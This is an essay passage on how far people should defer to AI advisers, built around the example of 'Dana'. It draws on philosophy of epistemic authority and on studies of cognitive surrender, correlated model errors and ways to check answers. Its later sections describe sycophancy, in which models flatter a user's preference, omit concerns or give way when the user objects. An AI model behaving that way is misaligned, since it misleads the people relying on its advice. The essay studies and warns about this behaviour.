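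Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), applied the same reasoning to AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. He argued that such a system's beliefs would probably be more likely than ours to be true on most topics, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* treats this as a heuristic for humanity as a whole. Bostrom introduced the principle while discussing which values to build into a superintelligence. People may be badly confused about what is right, or even about what they want, and could let the system do part of the work of finding out.

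The principle is hard to reject as stated, but it concerns the system's opinion, and Dana sees only its output. A system could be capable of excellent estimates and still tell users what they want to hear. Bostrom's premise covers only the system's ability, while a definition by the philosopher Christoph Jäger requires an authority to be both able and prepared to help.

### What pre-emption loses

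No authority considers everything, which is an old objection to letting advice replace one's own reasons. An AI may lack relevant information, such as the fact that a bridge is under repair. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) argues that AI strengthens this objection. When a system has an excellent record and nobody can follow its workings, users tend to assume that it has already allowed for whatever they know.

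Pre-emptionists can answer that Raz never meant a directive to replace reasons that the authority had no chance to consider. Dana can also type in the missing fact and ask again, which she can't do with a textbook, so the AI can take her reason into account before she sets it aside. This works for a fact about a bridge, but less well for something she would struggle to put into words, such as how her mother sounded on the phone.

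A different problem arises when the person and the authority agree. Suppose Dana has read her contract and concluded that she can leave with a month's notice, and the AI then gives the same answer. If its answer replaces her reasons, she now believes this only because the AI said so, and no longer because of what she read. Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, argues that replacing one's own reasons, called pre-emption, gives especially bad results in cases like this.

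Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend pre-emption, the view that an authority's advice should replace one's own reasons, by arguing that the authority's opinion undermines the source of those reasons. Similarly, someone who learns that their watch is unreliable doesn't average its time with the station clock's. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends their argument as part of a narrower version of pre-emption, which permits rational disagreement with an authority in a limited range of cases.

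But a judgement that is right 80% of the time is much better than a broken watch. In the yes-or-no example, the AI is about 99% likely to be right when the person's own judgement agrees with it, and about 83% likely when it doesn't. Someone who discards their own judgement gives the same answers as the AI but can no longer tell which of them are less likely to be right.

That can cost money. Suppose a mistake about the notice period would cost Dana $2,000, and a lawyer would catch it for $150. At the AI's overall error rate of 5%, her expected loss is $100, so the lawyer isn't worth paying. If her own reading disagreed with the AI's, the chance of error would be about 17% and the expected loss about $350, so the lawyer would be well worth paying. Even if Dana follows the AI on every question she can't get checked, she still needs her own reading to know when to pay for a check. I think this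 is the best reason to keep using one's own judgement, and it never requires her to overrule the AI by herself.

Deference can also keep people following an authority that deserves no trust. Jennifer Lackey raises this objection using the examples of corrupt communities and predatory experts, whose followers have been taught to set aside the reasons that would expose them. Lange thinks AI is worse in this respect, because it can shape what its users see and doesn't show the hesitation and inconsistency that reveal bad human experts. This claim is overstated for today's chatbots, whose answers often include doubts and explanations, although an explanation may not reflect how the system reached its answer.

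Zagzebski replies that trust in an authority always rests on the follower's continuing judgement. She writes that a Catholic may conscientiously reject one of the Church's teachings, but that frequent rejections weaken the belief that the Church is generally more likely to be right. Raz allowed for another safeguard by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones. If only one of thirty numbers has a decimal fraction, a whole-number total is clearly wrong, even if it is off by very little. An error of several thousand may go unnoticed until somebody redoes the sum.

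Someone who follows an AI's advice can spot an absurd recommendation without working through the question again, but a consistent bias is harder to detect when each recommendation is plausible. If an AI's salary suggestions are always 5% too low, no single one looks wrong, and a user would discover the bias only by comparing many of them with figures from other sources.

The remaining objection is that pre-emption leaves people without their own reasons for their beliefs. Dormandy (2017) argues that a person who has good reasons for a belief but doesn't use them does not hold it in a justified way. Dormandy would instead let people base a belief on both their own reasons and the authority's word. Lange gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features of the case mattered, and who stops using their own medical reasoning.

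*Dangers of deference* (2022) points out that people who adopt someone else's opinion don't get the detail behind it, so they can't update it properly on new evidence. Suppose Dana accepts the job on the AI's word and the firm then moves her start date by three months. If she never knew whether timing played any part in the recommendation, she can't tell whether the recommendation still holds. The same post suggests that people who habitually defer stop looking for information, since they expect to defer regardless of what they find.

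A pre-emptionist can correctly reply that Dana still has her page of reasons in a drawer, and that she can ask the AI again about the new start date. The strength of this reply depends on whether the person wrote down their reasons before asking, so it is weakest for someone who has asked the AI first for years and has no such page.

### Lange's total evidence view

Lange proposes that the output of an AI with a proven advantage should be a contributory reason, one that is added to the user's other reasons instead of replacing them. In practice, the user defers by default but withholds or reconsiders deference if any of four conditions holds. The examples and the last column are mine.

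| Condition for withholding deference | Example | What Dana needs in order to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| The question lies outside the AI's validated domain | An AI tested on employment law advises on her marriage | Knowledge of what the tests covered |
| There are signs of bias or recurring error | Its salary suggestions keep coming out low | Correct figures for many cases |
| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | An employment lawyer reads the clause differently | A second source, and some idea of how good it is |
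| She has evidence that the AI plausibly didn't consider | The bridge repairs | Some idea of what the answer took into account |

These conditions are sensible, and Dana could use them right away. But if none of them applies, she is to defer, and her other reasons then affect the result no more than they would under pre-emption. Raz and Hexsel also allow exceptions, so Lange differs little in practice from a moderate pre-emptionist. Under a strict total evidence view, Dana's own reading of the contract could raise or lower her confidence in every case. Lange's procedure has no step for this, so Dana could not use it to decide when to pay for the lawyer.

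It is right, though, to leave Dana's disagreement with the AI off the list. The yes-or-no arithmetic suggests that disagreement doesn't belong there, which critics of deference tend to miss.

Lange claims that the account helps to prevent the loss of expertise, because experts have to stay active to notice when the conditions apply. This seems backwards to me, because needing an ability doesn't preserve it. A radiologist who defers on nearly every scan may be told to watch for recurring errors and still slowly lose the ability to see them. Experiments would have to show how much skill people lose by regularly taking advice, but if they lose a lot, Lange's safeguards weaken just as people come to rely on them.

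Some of the conditions would weaken more than others. Dana needs little expertise to get a second opinion or to know about a bridge, but she needs to know the subject to spot a recurring error or a question slightly outside what the system can handle. The obvious fix is for the person to sometimes commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. This would take some time, but it would exercise the skill and produce a record of disagreements to check.

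The account may also have limited scope. Lange concludes that few current systems qualify as authorities, since they would need sustained accuracy in a domain, continuing checks on their reliability, and some way for users to detect problems. Narrow medical imaging systems come closest. Models have become more accurate since Lange wrote, but accuracy alone doesn't provide those checks. Nobody has validated a general chatbot on questions such as whether someone should take a job three hours from their parents. Under a strict reading, Dana should therefore not defer to the chatbot on most of what she would ask, including many questions on which it is probably better than she is. The account leaves open how much weight she should then give its answers.

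### Deference on moral questions

Suppose Dana's real worry is whether she would wrong her parents by moving away while her father's health is failing, and the AI tells her she wouldn't. If she believes this only because the AI is usually right, many philosophers would see a problem that they wouldn't see if she trusted the AI for the same reason about the notice period.

One explanation, defended by Alison Hills, is that morality calls for understanding as well as correct answers. A person who understands why an action is right can do it for that reason, explain it to the people it affects, and handle the next case when the details differ. Dana can tell her mother what the AI concluded, but not why it would be all right to go. Nobody minds deferring to the AI about the notice period, because all that matters there is the correct number of weeks.

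The other explanation is that moral advice is harder to check. An adviser's record on tax or X-rays can be compared with results, however imperfectly. There is no such record for advice about obligations to one's parents, and people who have thought hard about morality disagree with each other. John Cottingham adds, in a criticism that Zagzebski discusses, that moral systems reflect the history that produced them. Both the authorities we pick and the judgement we use to pick them may share the distortions of our own time.

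Zagzebski partly accepts the point about understanding. She says testimony can't pass on moral understanding, though other people can help someone reach it. But she holds that taking a moral belief on authority is justified in the same way as taking any other belief on authority, and that the widespread refusal to take moral beliefs this way is incoherent. On her view, Dana lacks understanding but may still be perfectly justified in her belief.

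David Enoch gives another reply, which concerns the people a mistake would harm. If an adviser is less likely than Dana to get her obligations wrong, then by insisting on her own judgement she exposes her father to a greater risk of neglect for the sake of her own moral achievement. This argument is strong when someone else would suffer from the error, but much weaker when the question is what sort of life Dana herself should want, which is where Raz's condition about deciding for oneself applies most clearly.

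Enoch's argument still depends on knowing that the adviser is better, and the objection about checking is strongest against this assumption. Zagzebski answers Cottingham that people can recognise wisdom across the centuries, as they do in Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha, and that traditions preserve it against passing fashions. No AI has comparable standing. Zagzebski's other test, whether a belief survives later reflection, is also less independent than it looks if Dana reflects with the same AI. If the AI is also sycophantic, the verdict that she may go could reflect little more than her own wish.

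Much of Dana's question is factual, though, including how quickly her father's condition is likely to progress, what paid care would cost, and whether her brother could do more. She can defer on these as she would on any other factual question, and they may matter more than any moral principle. For the rest, she can ask the AI for its argument instead of its verdict. If the argument is that her father needs someone nearby only on weekdays and that her brother has already offered, she can check that with both of them.

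## Judging an adviser who knows more than you do

Dana can phone her brother to check what the AI says about his offer, but to check its estimate of how quickly her father's illness will progress, she would have to learn a good deal of medicine. If she already knew it, she would hardly need to ask. She needs some other basis for trusting an answer like that. Patients have the same problem with surgeons, but they can look at licences and complication rates. A general chatbot has no comparable credentials for most of what people ask it.

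### What people do when some of the answers are wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how well people separate an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Their pooled analysis of three preregistered experiments covers 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts. Each person faced seven puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

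Most participants could choose whether to consult GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, each with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the chat. Those with access opened it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half the advice was wrong. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

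In the second experiment, the researchers gave about half of the 485 participants a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit cut accuracy by 14 percentage points for people without the AI and by 13 for people with it. In the third, with 450 participants, the researchers paid one group 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right advice. The researchers always combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell from the results whether one or both helped.

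The table gives the share of puzzles that people answered correctly. I calculated the last column from these figures. For the second experiment, the two columns with AI cover only people who opened the chat at least twice.

| Experiment and group | No AI | AI right | AI wrong | AI accuracy needed for access to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% | 44% |
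| Second, 30-second limit | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% | 35% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

### When following the AI pays

Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Whether people would do better to resist depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right on a share p of the puzzles, people in the first experiment should get 71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) percent correct. That equals the 45.8% they get alone when p = 14.3/39.5, or about 0.36. Access to the AI therefore improves accuracy if the AI is right more than about 36% of the time, as long as people use it the way they did in the experiment.

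If the AI were right 95% of the time, people who behaved the same way would get 69% of the puzzles right. They would get 95% right by always copying the AI, and most of the difference comes from puzzles on which they never opened the chat. With an adviser that good, people miss more correct answers by asking too seldom than by accepting its advice too readily.

Paid participants who received feedback did much better on their own, so an AI had to be better to help them. Even they lost about 19 points when the AI was wrong.

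Shaw and Nave themselves write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy. Their participants also had a reasonable basis for trusting the chatbot, since chatbots usually get puzzles like these right, but the researchers had deliberately made that past experience misleading by giving this one hidden instructions. Across the three experiments, when people opened the chat and got a wrong answer, they adopted it 73% of the time. The experiments count every such case as surrender, whether the person read the explanation carefully and found it convincing or just copied the number.

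More worryingly, people's acceptance of the advice depended little on whether it was right. If half of an AI's answers were right, the follow rates from the first experiment imply that about 54% of the answers people accepted would be right, only four points better than if they accepted every answer. Payment and feedback would raise the figure to about 62%. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, quotes Shaw as saying that "the key issue is calibration", which here means knowing when to rely on the AI.

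These puzzles were also easy to check. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. People who miss errors that take five seconds to find will probably do no better at finding errors in a prognosis or a point of tax law.

Explanations did not solve the problem, because the wrong answers also came with explanations. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes a plausible explanation, which people find coherent, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. A plausible explanation that is not faithful may give people unwarranted confidence. Explanations are more useful when they contain something people can look up, such as the sources in the dermatology study, though even those could mislead.

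### Keeping a record

The most direct evidence about an adviser is its record on your own questions. Before a decision with a clear outcome, Dana can write down her own forecast, then the AI's, and add the result later. This record is the obvious way to find the recurring errors that Lange tells users to watch for.

A short record can reveal a steady bias. If the AI's repair estimates were as likely to be too high as too low, eight bills in a row would come in above them only once in 256 times. Error rates take much longer to measure. An adviser that is right 95% of the time makes an average of one mistake in 20 questions, but one that is right 85% of the time still has about an 18% chance of making no more than one.

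Dana can compare the AI's probability forecasts with her own using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that her house will sell by June, the AI gives 90%, and it sells by then. Her score is 0.4² = 0.16 and the AI's is 0.1² = 0.01. One sale proves very little, since a reckless forecaster who said 100% would have scored even better, but the averages become informative over fifty forecasts.

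The record also shows who was right when Dana and the AI disagreed, which she needs to know before she overrules the AI. In the earlier yes-or-no example, however, she would have to log 100 questions to collect 23 disagreements, and by then the provider may have replaced the model. A record also can't show how the option she turned down would have turned out, so it is more useful for judging advice about repair bills than advice about jobs.

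The closest experimental evidence for keeping such a record comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Their participants learned the result within seconds, but Dana might wait months.

### Questions with known answers, and the voting tests

A quicker method is to ask the AI questions you already know the answers to. Dana could quiz it on the regulations in her line of work. This soon exposes an adviser that is bad at a subject, but a perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. An AI that is wrong 10% of the time will still answer 30 questions correctly about once in 24 tries.

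A bigger difficulty is that the questions Dana can mark may be unlike the ones she needs answered. For example, in June 2026, before that November's US midterm elections, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six chatbots election questions about ten states, with web search switched on (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). When questions were built around false or misleading claims, such as rumours about voting machines, the chatbots mostly refuted the claims, and none affirmed them more than 4% of the time. But on ordinary matters such as registration, identification and postal voting, 29% of the English answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Two answers from Meta's chatbot gave the wrong date for Election Day.

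Someone who had tested these chatbots on famous controversies would have been reassured, and might then have trusted them about a registration deadline and missed it. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that ordinary voting questions are hard because the answers differ by state, county and even precinct, and change with every election. An AI can find many pages about a well-known rumour, but perhaps only one current page about a county's rules, alongside several from earlier elections.

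A larger test that autumn found similar weaknesses. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In 5.9% of cases, the answer could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The error rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

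These rates may not hold for all voters, because De la Fuente and colleagues chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and they reached five of the six chatbots through developer interfaces, which can lack the election safeguards in the consumer apps. Still, the results show that a strong AI can fail on a local, current fact that a clerk at the county office would know.

A chatbot's answers give little sign of when they are wrong. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the Open Data Institute found that chatbots rarely admitted they didn't know something about UK public services, and tried to answer every question. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear link between the kinds of sources a chatbot cited and its accuracy. If Dana moves for the new job and needs to register to vote, a useful test would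 be to ask the chatbot about the rules in her present county, which she can look up, since that question is at least local and current too.

### Asking a second AI

Many people would compare the answers of two chatbots. How much that helps depends on how often both make the same mistake, for which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each AI accepts as true, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

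p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one AI accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept only 0.5% of false claims, and their disagreements would reveal 90% of the better AI's mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the written answers of the models they tested. If the two AIs' errors were correlated that much, both would accept 2.1% of false claims, and their disagreements would reveal 57% of the better AI's mistakes.

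Choosing the second AI from a different developer helped little in their tests of 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In one set of comparisons, which used verdicts read from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a second way of reading the activity. Making the second AI more accurate would usually help more than making it more different from the first.

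Adding more models soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI models judge the same items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. A standard formula converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

By this formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong at once on 5.1% of items, which would almost never have happened if their errors were independent.

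Taking a majority vote among several models can be less accurate than relying on the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Better models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models' errors were more strongly correlated.

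Voting, like any other way of combining answers, also can't help with a question that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 frontier models, found such questions in open-ended mathematics and programming but hardly any in multiple-choice tests. People mostly ask chatbots open-ended questions, so multiple-choice results may overstate how much a second opinion helps.

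Asking the same AI again is an even weaker check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed models' answers to questions that were each asked 50 times. On 77% of the hard science questions, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. In a smaller test, newer Claude models also confidently repeated wrong answers. A model's stated confidence was not clearly a better guide than repetition, though Ding compared the two on only 50 questions.

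It is still worth asking a second AI, because it may disagree with the first. If two chatbots give Dana different notice periods, at least one of them is wrong, and she knows to read the contract. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so on those questions the answers would have differed even if all the other models were wrong. When the chatbots agree, she should be only somewhat more confident than she was after the first answer.

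### Asking for the opposite

Dana can also check whether one AI contradicts itself. In one conversation she asks whether she can leave with one month's notice, and in a new one she asks whether she must give more. If the AI says yes to both, one answer is wrong, and she knows this without knowing any employment law.

Gorbett and colleagues use the same idea to find errors that two models share. In their example, two models judge 100 pairs of opposite claims, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, and the contradiction reveals the error. In the other 4, they reject the true claim, so their answers look just as consistent as correct ones. In their experiments, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. Contradictions would reveal fewer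 errors in a model that has learned to be consistent, even if it made just as many mistakes.

Another version is to ask for the best case against the recommendation. This may turn up a fact that the first answer left out, such as a clause that makes Dana repay her moving costs if she leaves within two years. But a capable AI can write a persuasive case against almost anything, so she learns very little from the fact that it wrote one. The clause is useful because she can look for it in the contract.

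### Results that are easier to check than to find

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Few people could quickly say which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 does. Many practical questions are similar. Dana might need half an hour to find the notice clause in a forty-page contract, but only a minute to read it once the AI has told her where it is. The county's registration deadline is also quick to check if the AI links to the official page.

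When this kind of check is available, it is better than the others because it tests the answer itself and doesn't depend on the AI's general reliability or on what a second AI has learned. But it can't be used for forecasts, and it often covers only part of the advice. Dana can confirm that a proposed budget adds up without learning whether a better one exists. She can also read clause 14 and miss the exception in clause 31 that the AI didn't mention.

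People also have to make the effort to check an adviser's claims. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which interfaces with a built-in verification step lowered people's trust in a misleading assistant. An AI's own fact-check is a poor substitute for people checking themselves. Trattner also cites work by DeVerna and colleagues showing that imperfect AI fact-checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

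### Sycophancy, and how to ask without revealing a preference

A sycophantic AI can give bad advice even when it is capable of giving the right answer. Open agreement is the easiest form of sycophancy to notice. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists others, including leaving out relevant concerns, matching the user's certainty regardless of the evidence, and abandoning a correct position because the user objected. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) adds evasive forms, in which the model rephrases the user's opinion, shifts to the user's feelings, or responds with a question that changes the subject. Omission is probably the hardest to catch, because every sentence in the answer can be true.

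Sycophancy weakens most of the checks described above. If Dana mentions her own forecast before asking for the AI's, her record of its forecasts will partly measure how much it copies her. If she tells two chatbots that she wants the job, both may recommend it to please her, and she may mistake their agreement for confirmation. Questions with known answers may not reveal the problem, because she has no preference about the answers for the AI to flatter. Asking "are you sure?" is a bad test if the AI gives way whenever a user objects. Checking the contract clause still works, because its wording doesn't depend on what she hopes.

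Small changes in wording can affect how much a model agrees. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested 106 models on questions that hinted at the answer the user wanted. Many resisted when the user fished for agreement by adding "right?", but agreed when the user stated the same preference plainly. They also agreed more when the user sounded unsure, in every wording tested. So Dana doesn't protect herself by sounding open-minded, because "Maybe I should take it?" could draw more agreement than "I should take it, right?"

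It is safer to give no hint. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT users describe asking neutral questions, writing in a colder, more technical tone, and telling the model to look for gaps in their views. Their accounts don't show how well these methods work, but the neutral questions at least fit the results from the 106 models.

For Dana, this means describing both jobs in the same detail and asking what counts for and against each. She should still share her values, such as wanting to see her parents every week, because the AI needs them to give relevant advice. But saying "I'm leaning towards taking it" mostly shows the AI which answer would please her. Values and leanings are not always easy to separate, and her choice of facts may reveal her preference even if her wording is neutral. Her preference may also be clear from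 earlier conversations, if the assistant remembers them.

She can test for this by asking twice, in separate conversations with memory switched off. She gives the same facts each time, but says in one conversation that she is inclined to accept and in the other that she is inclined to refuse. If the recommendation changes with her inclination, she should ignore it and keep only the facts she can check. If it stays the same, her stated preference probably isn't the reason for it, though the AI could still be wrong for another reason.

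## When to ask and what to ask for

Dana doesn't have time to run these checks on every decision, and for many decisions she needn't ask at all. A simple rule compares what the advice is likely to gain her with what it costs to get:

value of asking = (chance that the advice changes her decision × average gain when it does) − time taken − practice lost

The average gain from changing an answer has to include changes for the worse. In the earlier yes-or-no example, always following the AI changes 19 answers for the better and 4 for the worse. If a right answer is worth $100 more than a wrong one, the 23 changes gain a net $1,500, or about $65 per change.

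Doctors' answers can also get better or worse after they consult an AI. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which, in one part, 43 doctors diagnosed written cases and then consulted an AI. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

Here is the rule applied to three of Dana's decisions, with made-up figures and her time valued at $30 an hour:

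| Decision | Chance of a change | Average gain from a change | Time | Practice lost | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to wear to the second interview | 30% | $2 | $1 | $0 | −$0.40 |
| How to answer a client's complaint | 25% | $40 | $2.50 | $10 | −$2.50 |
| Whether to take the job | 10% | $20,000 | $90 | $50 | $1,860 |

For Dana, advice about clothes is probably worth less than the two minutes it takes to ask. The job offer is worth asking about even if she is almost sure she will ignore the advice, because any chance above 0.7% that it changes her decision is enough to justify the time.

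Whether she should ask about the complaint is less obvious, because answering it herself may be useful practice. If the practice has no value, she should ask. Suppose, though, that she answers one complaint a week, sometimes on the phone with no time to consult anyone. If writing this reply herself makes each of her next 50 replies 20 cents better, the practice is worth $10, and she should write it alone. She could also write ten replies herself and then ask the AI to review them together, which would take less time per reply and keep most of the practice.

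If an assistant could settle the clothes question in ten seconds, asking would take only 8 cents' worth of Dana's time and would be worthwhile. As AI gets faster and more accurate, under the rule Dana should ask about almost everything except what Dana wants to practise. Anyone who dislikes that result has to argue that the rule leaves something out, such as the value of making one's own decisions.

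It is hard to guess how likely advice is to change a decision, and people's opinion of an adviser is a poor guide. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, even though the advice didn't change their donations. Dana could instead look through her record of past advice and count how often it changed what she did. A low count doesn't necessarily mean she should ask less, since she may have been ignoring good advice.

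Dana should ask for advice when she may be missing a fact that would make one option much better than the other. She doesn't need advice just because a decision feels hard. If two removal firms are equally good and quote $1,000 and $1,010, advice could easily change her choice but would save her at most $10.

### Deciding first or asking first

If Dana does ask, she can form her own view first or go straight to the AI. Committing to a view first protects people against bad advice, but it also makes them less likely to take good advice.

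In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI's findings along with the X-ray, and others recorded a provisional diagnosis first. Those who recorded a diagnosis first rarely revised it, and they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no more time overall but found the AI less useful. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but seeing its findings at the start improved their diagnoses only marginally, because they also accepted more of its mistakes.

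*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports a larger experiment, with 199 people in the analysis. They looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some saw the advice immediately. Others had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. These three obstacles, which researchers call cognitive forcing, reduced the share of people who followed wrong advice about the ingredient from 64% to 48%. But overall accuracy barely changed (56% with immediate advice and 57% with the obstacles), and people found the systems with obstacles more complex.

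The obstacles would probably reduce accuracy with a better AI. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with an obstacle. When the AI was wrong, they chose the right ingredient about 8% of the time with immediate advice and 27% with an obstacle. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, their accuracy would be 69% with immediate advice and 65% with an obstacle. This calculation is rough, because the five-point difference when the AI was right may be due to chance. But it shows how the case for making people commit first weakens as advice improves.

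The obstacles also don't work for everyone. When the advice in the meal experiment was wrong, they clearly improved decisions only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three such methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. But *First Impressions* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made diabetes predictions more accurate.

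The best order also depends on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read conflicting documents about a civic problem and write an essay defending a decision. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes and could use GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none. The essay score was mostly the number of valid arguments.

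| Access to the AI | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Memory of the documents, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the AI from the start. Those given 30 minutes seemed to do better if they began alone, although none of the differences between pairs of 30-minute groups was large enough to rule out chance. With 30 minutes, the one clear advantage of getting the AI late rather than not at all was that people wrote less one-sided essays, with about as many arguments.

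People did well on these essays by taking in the documents and making many arguments. In diagnosis, where the AI's answer is valuable, Everett and colleagues found a small advantage for asking the AI first. The three-point difference in overall scores could easily be chance, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Doctors who gave their own answer first took about a minute longer on a ten-minute case, which could also be chance. More than 95% of each group enjoyed using the system.

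The doctors who answered first also pasted their answers into the chat, and this seems to have influenced the AI, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them. When it hadn't seen any, its answer included all three diagnoses from a doctor who answered first on the same case only 3% of the time.

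This is another reason for Dana to keep her written view out of the conversation until the AI has answered. She still has to be willing to change her mind. Research by Kirkebøen and colleagues, cited by Fogliato and colleagues, found that people who reverse a decision feel more regret afterwards, even when the reversal improves the result. Writing "about 60% for taking the job" instead of "take the job" might help, since moving to 75% feels less like a reversal.

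Someone with ten minutes before a deadline should probably ask the AI first. If someone will live with a decision for years, the stakes justify spending an evening forming their own view before asking.

### Help on request

Deciding first is difficult when an answer is always one click away. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani studied this problem in a 12-week field experiment with chess-club members. Glessmer reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that there were 216 participants, about half of them 18 or younger, and that the researchers paid them $10 plus bonuses of up to $150.

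*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's own page, describes two groups of chess players who trained on the same app. The app alerted them when a position contained an especially good move, but didn't reveal it. After they moved, it confirmed their choice or showed and explained the move they had missed. One group could also press a button at any time to reveal the best move. By the end, players with the button had improved by 30% and players without it by 64%.

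Both groups in the experiment received the same automatic help, but one could also request more. Secondary accounts can make it seem that the groups differed only in who started the exchange. PYMNTS's *Wharton Study Finds Structured AI Improves Learning More Than On-Demand Help*, for example, describes one group as receiving guidance at set intervals and the other as requesting it. The experiment shows that adding answers on request to a good training system made people learn much less. It can't show whether asking for help is worse than receiving it unasked, because that would require a third group that received as many revealed moves without requesting them.

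INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that players' use of the button rose from about five requests per game in the first week to 11 in the last. Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made training less rewarding. If learning were proportional to the number of games played, this drop would have cut the 64% gain to about 49%. The missing games might therefore explain a little under half of the gap, and what happened during the games would explain the rest.

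In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani says the players admitted knowing that the button was bad for their learning but still clicked it when a position was difficult. The gap remained when the researchers tested them again weeks later. More motivated players lost less from having the button, but more skilled players did not, so being good at her job may not protect Dana.

Players learned less when they asked for help with positions that were difficult but within their ability, while help with very easy or very hard positions had little effect on learning. This makes it easier to estimate the practice term in the rule. Dana loses little practice by asking about something she could do easily or could never have worked out. She loses most by asking about the client complaint that she could handle with twenty minutes' thought.

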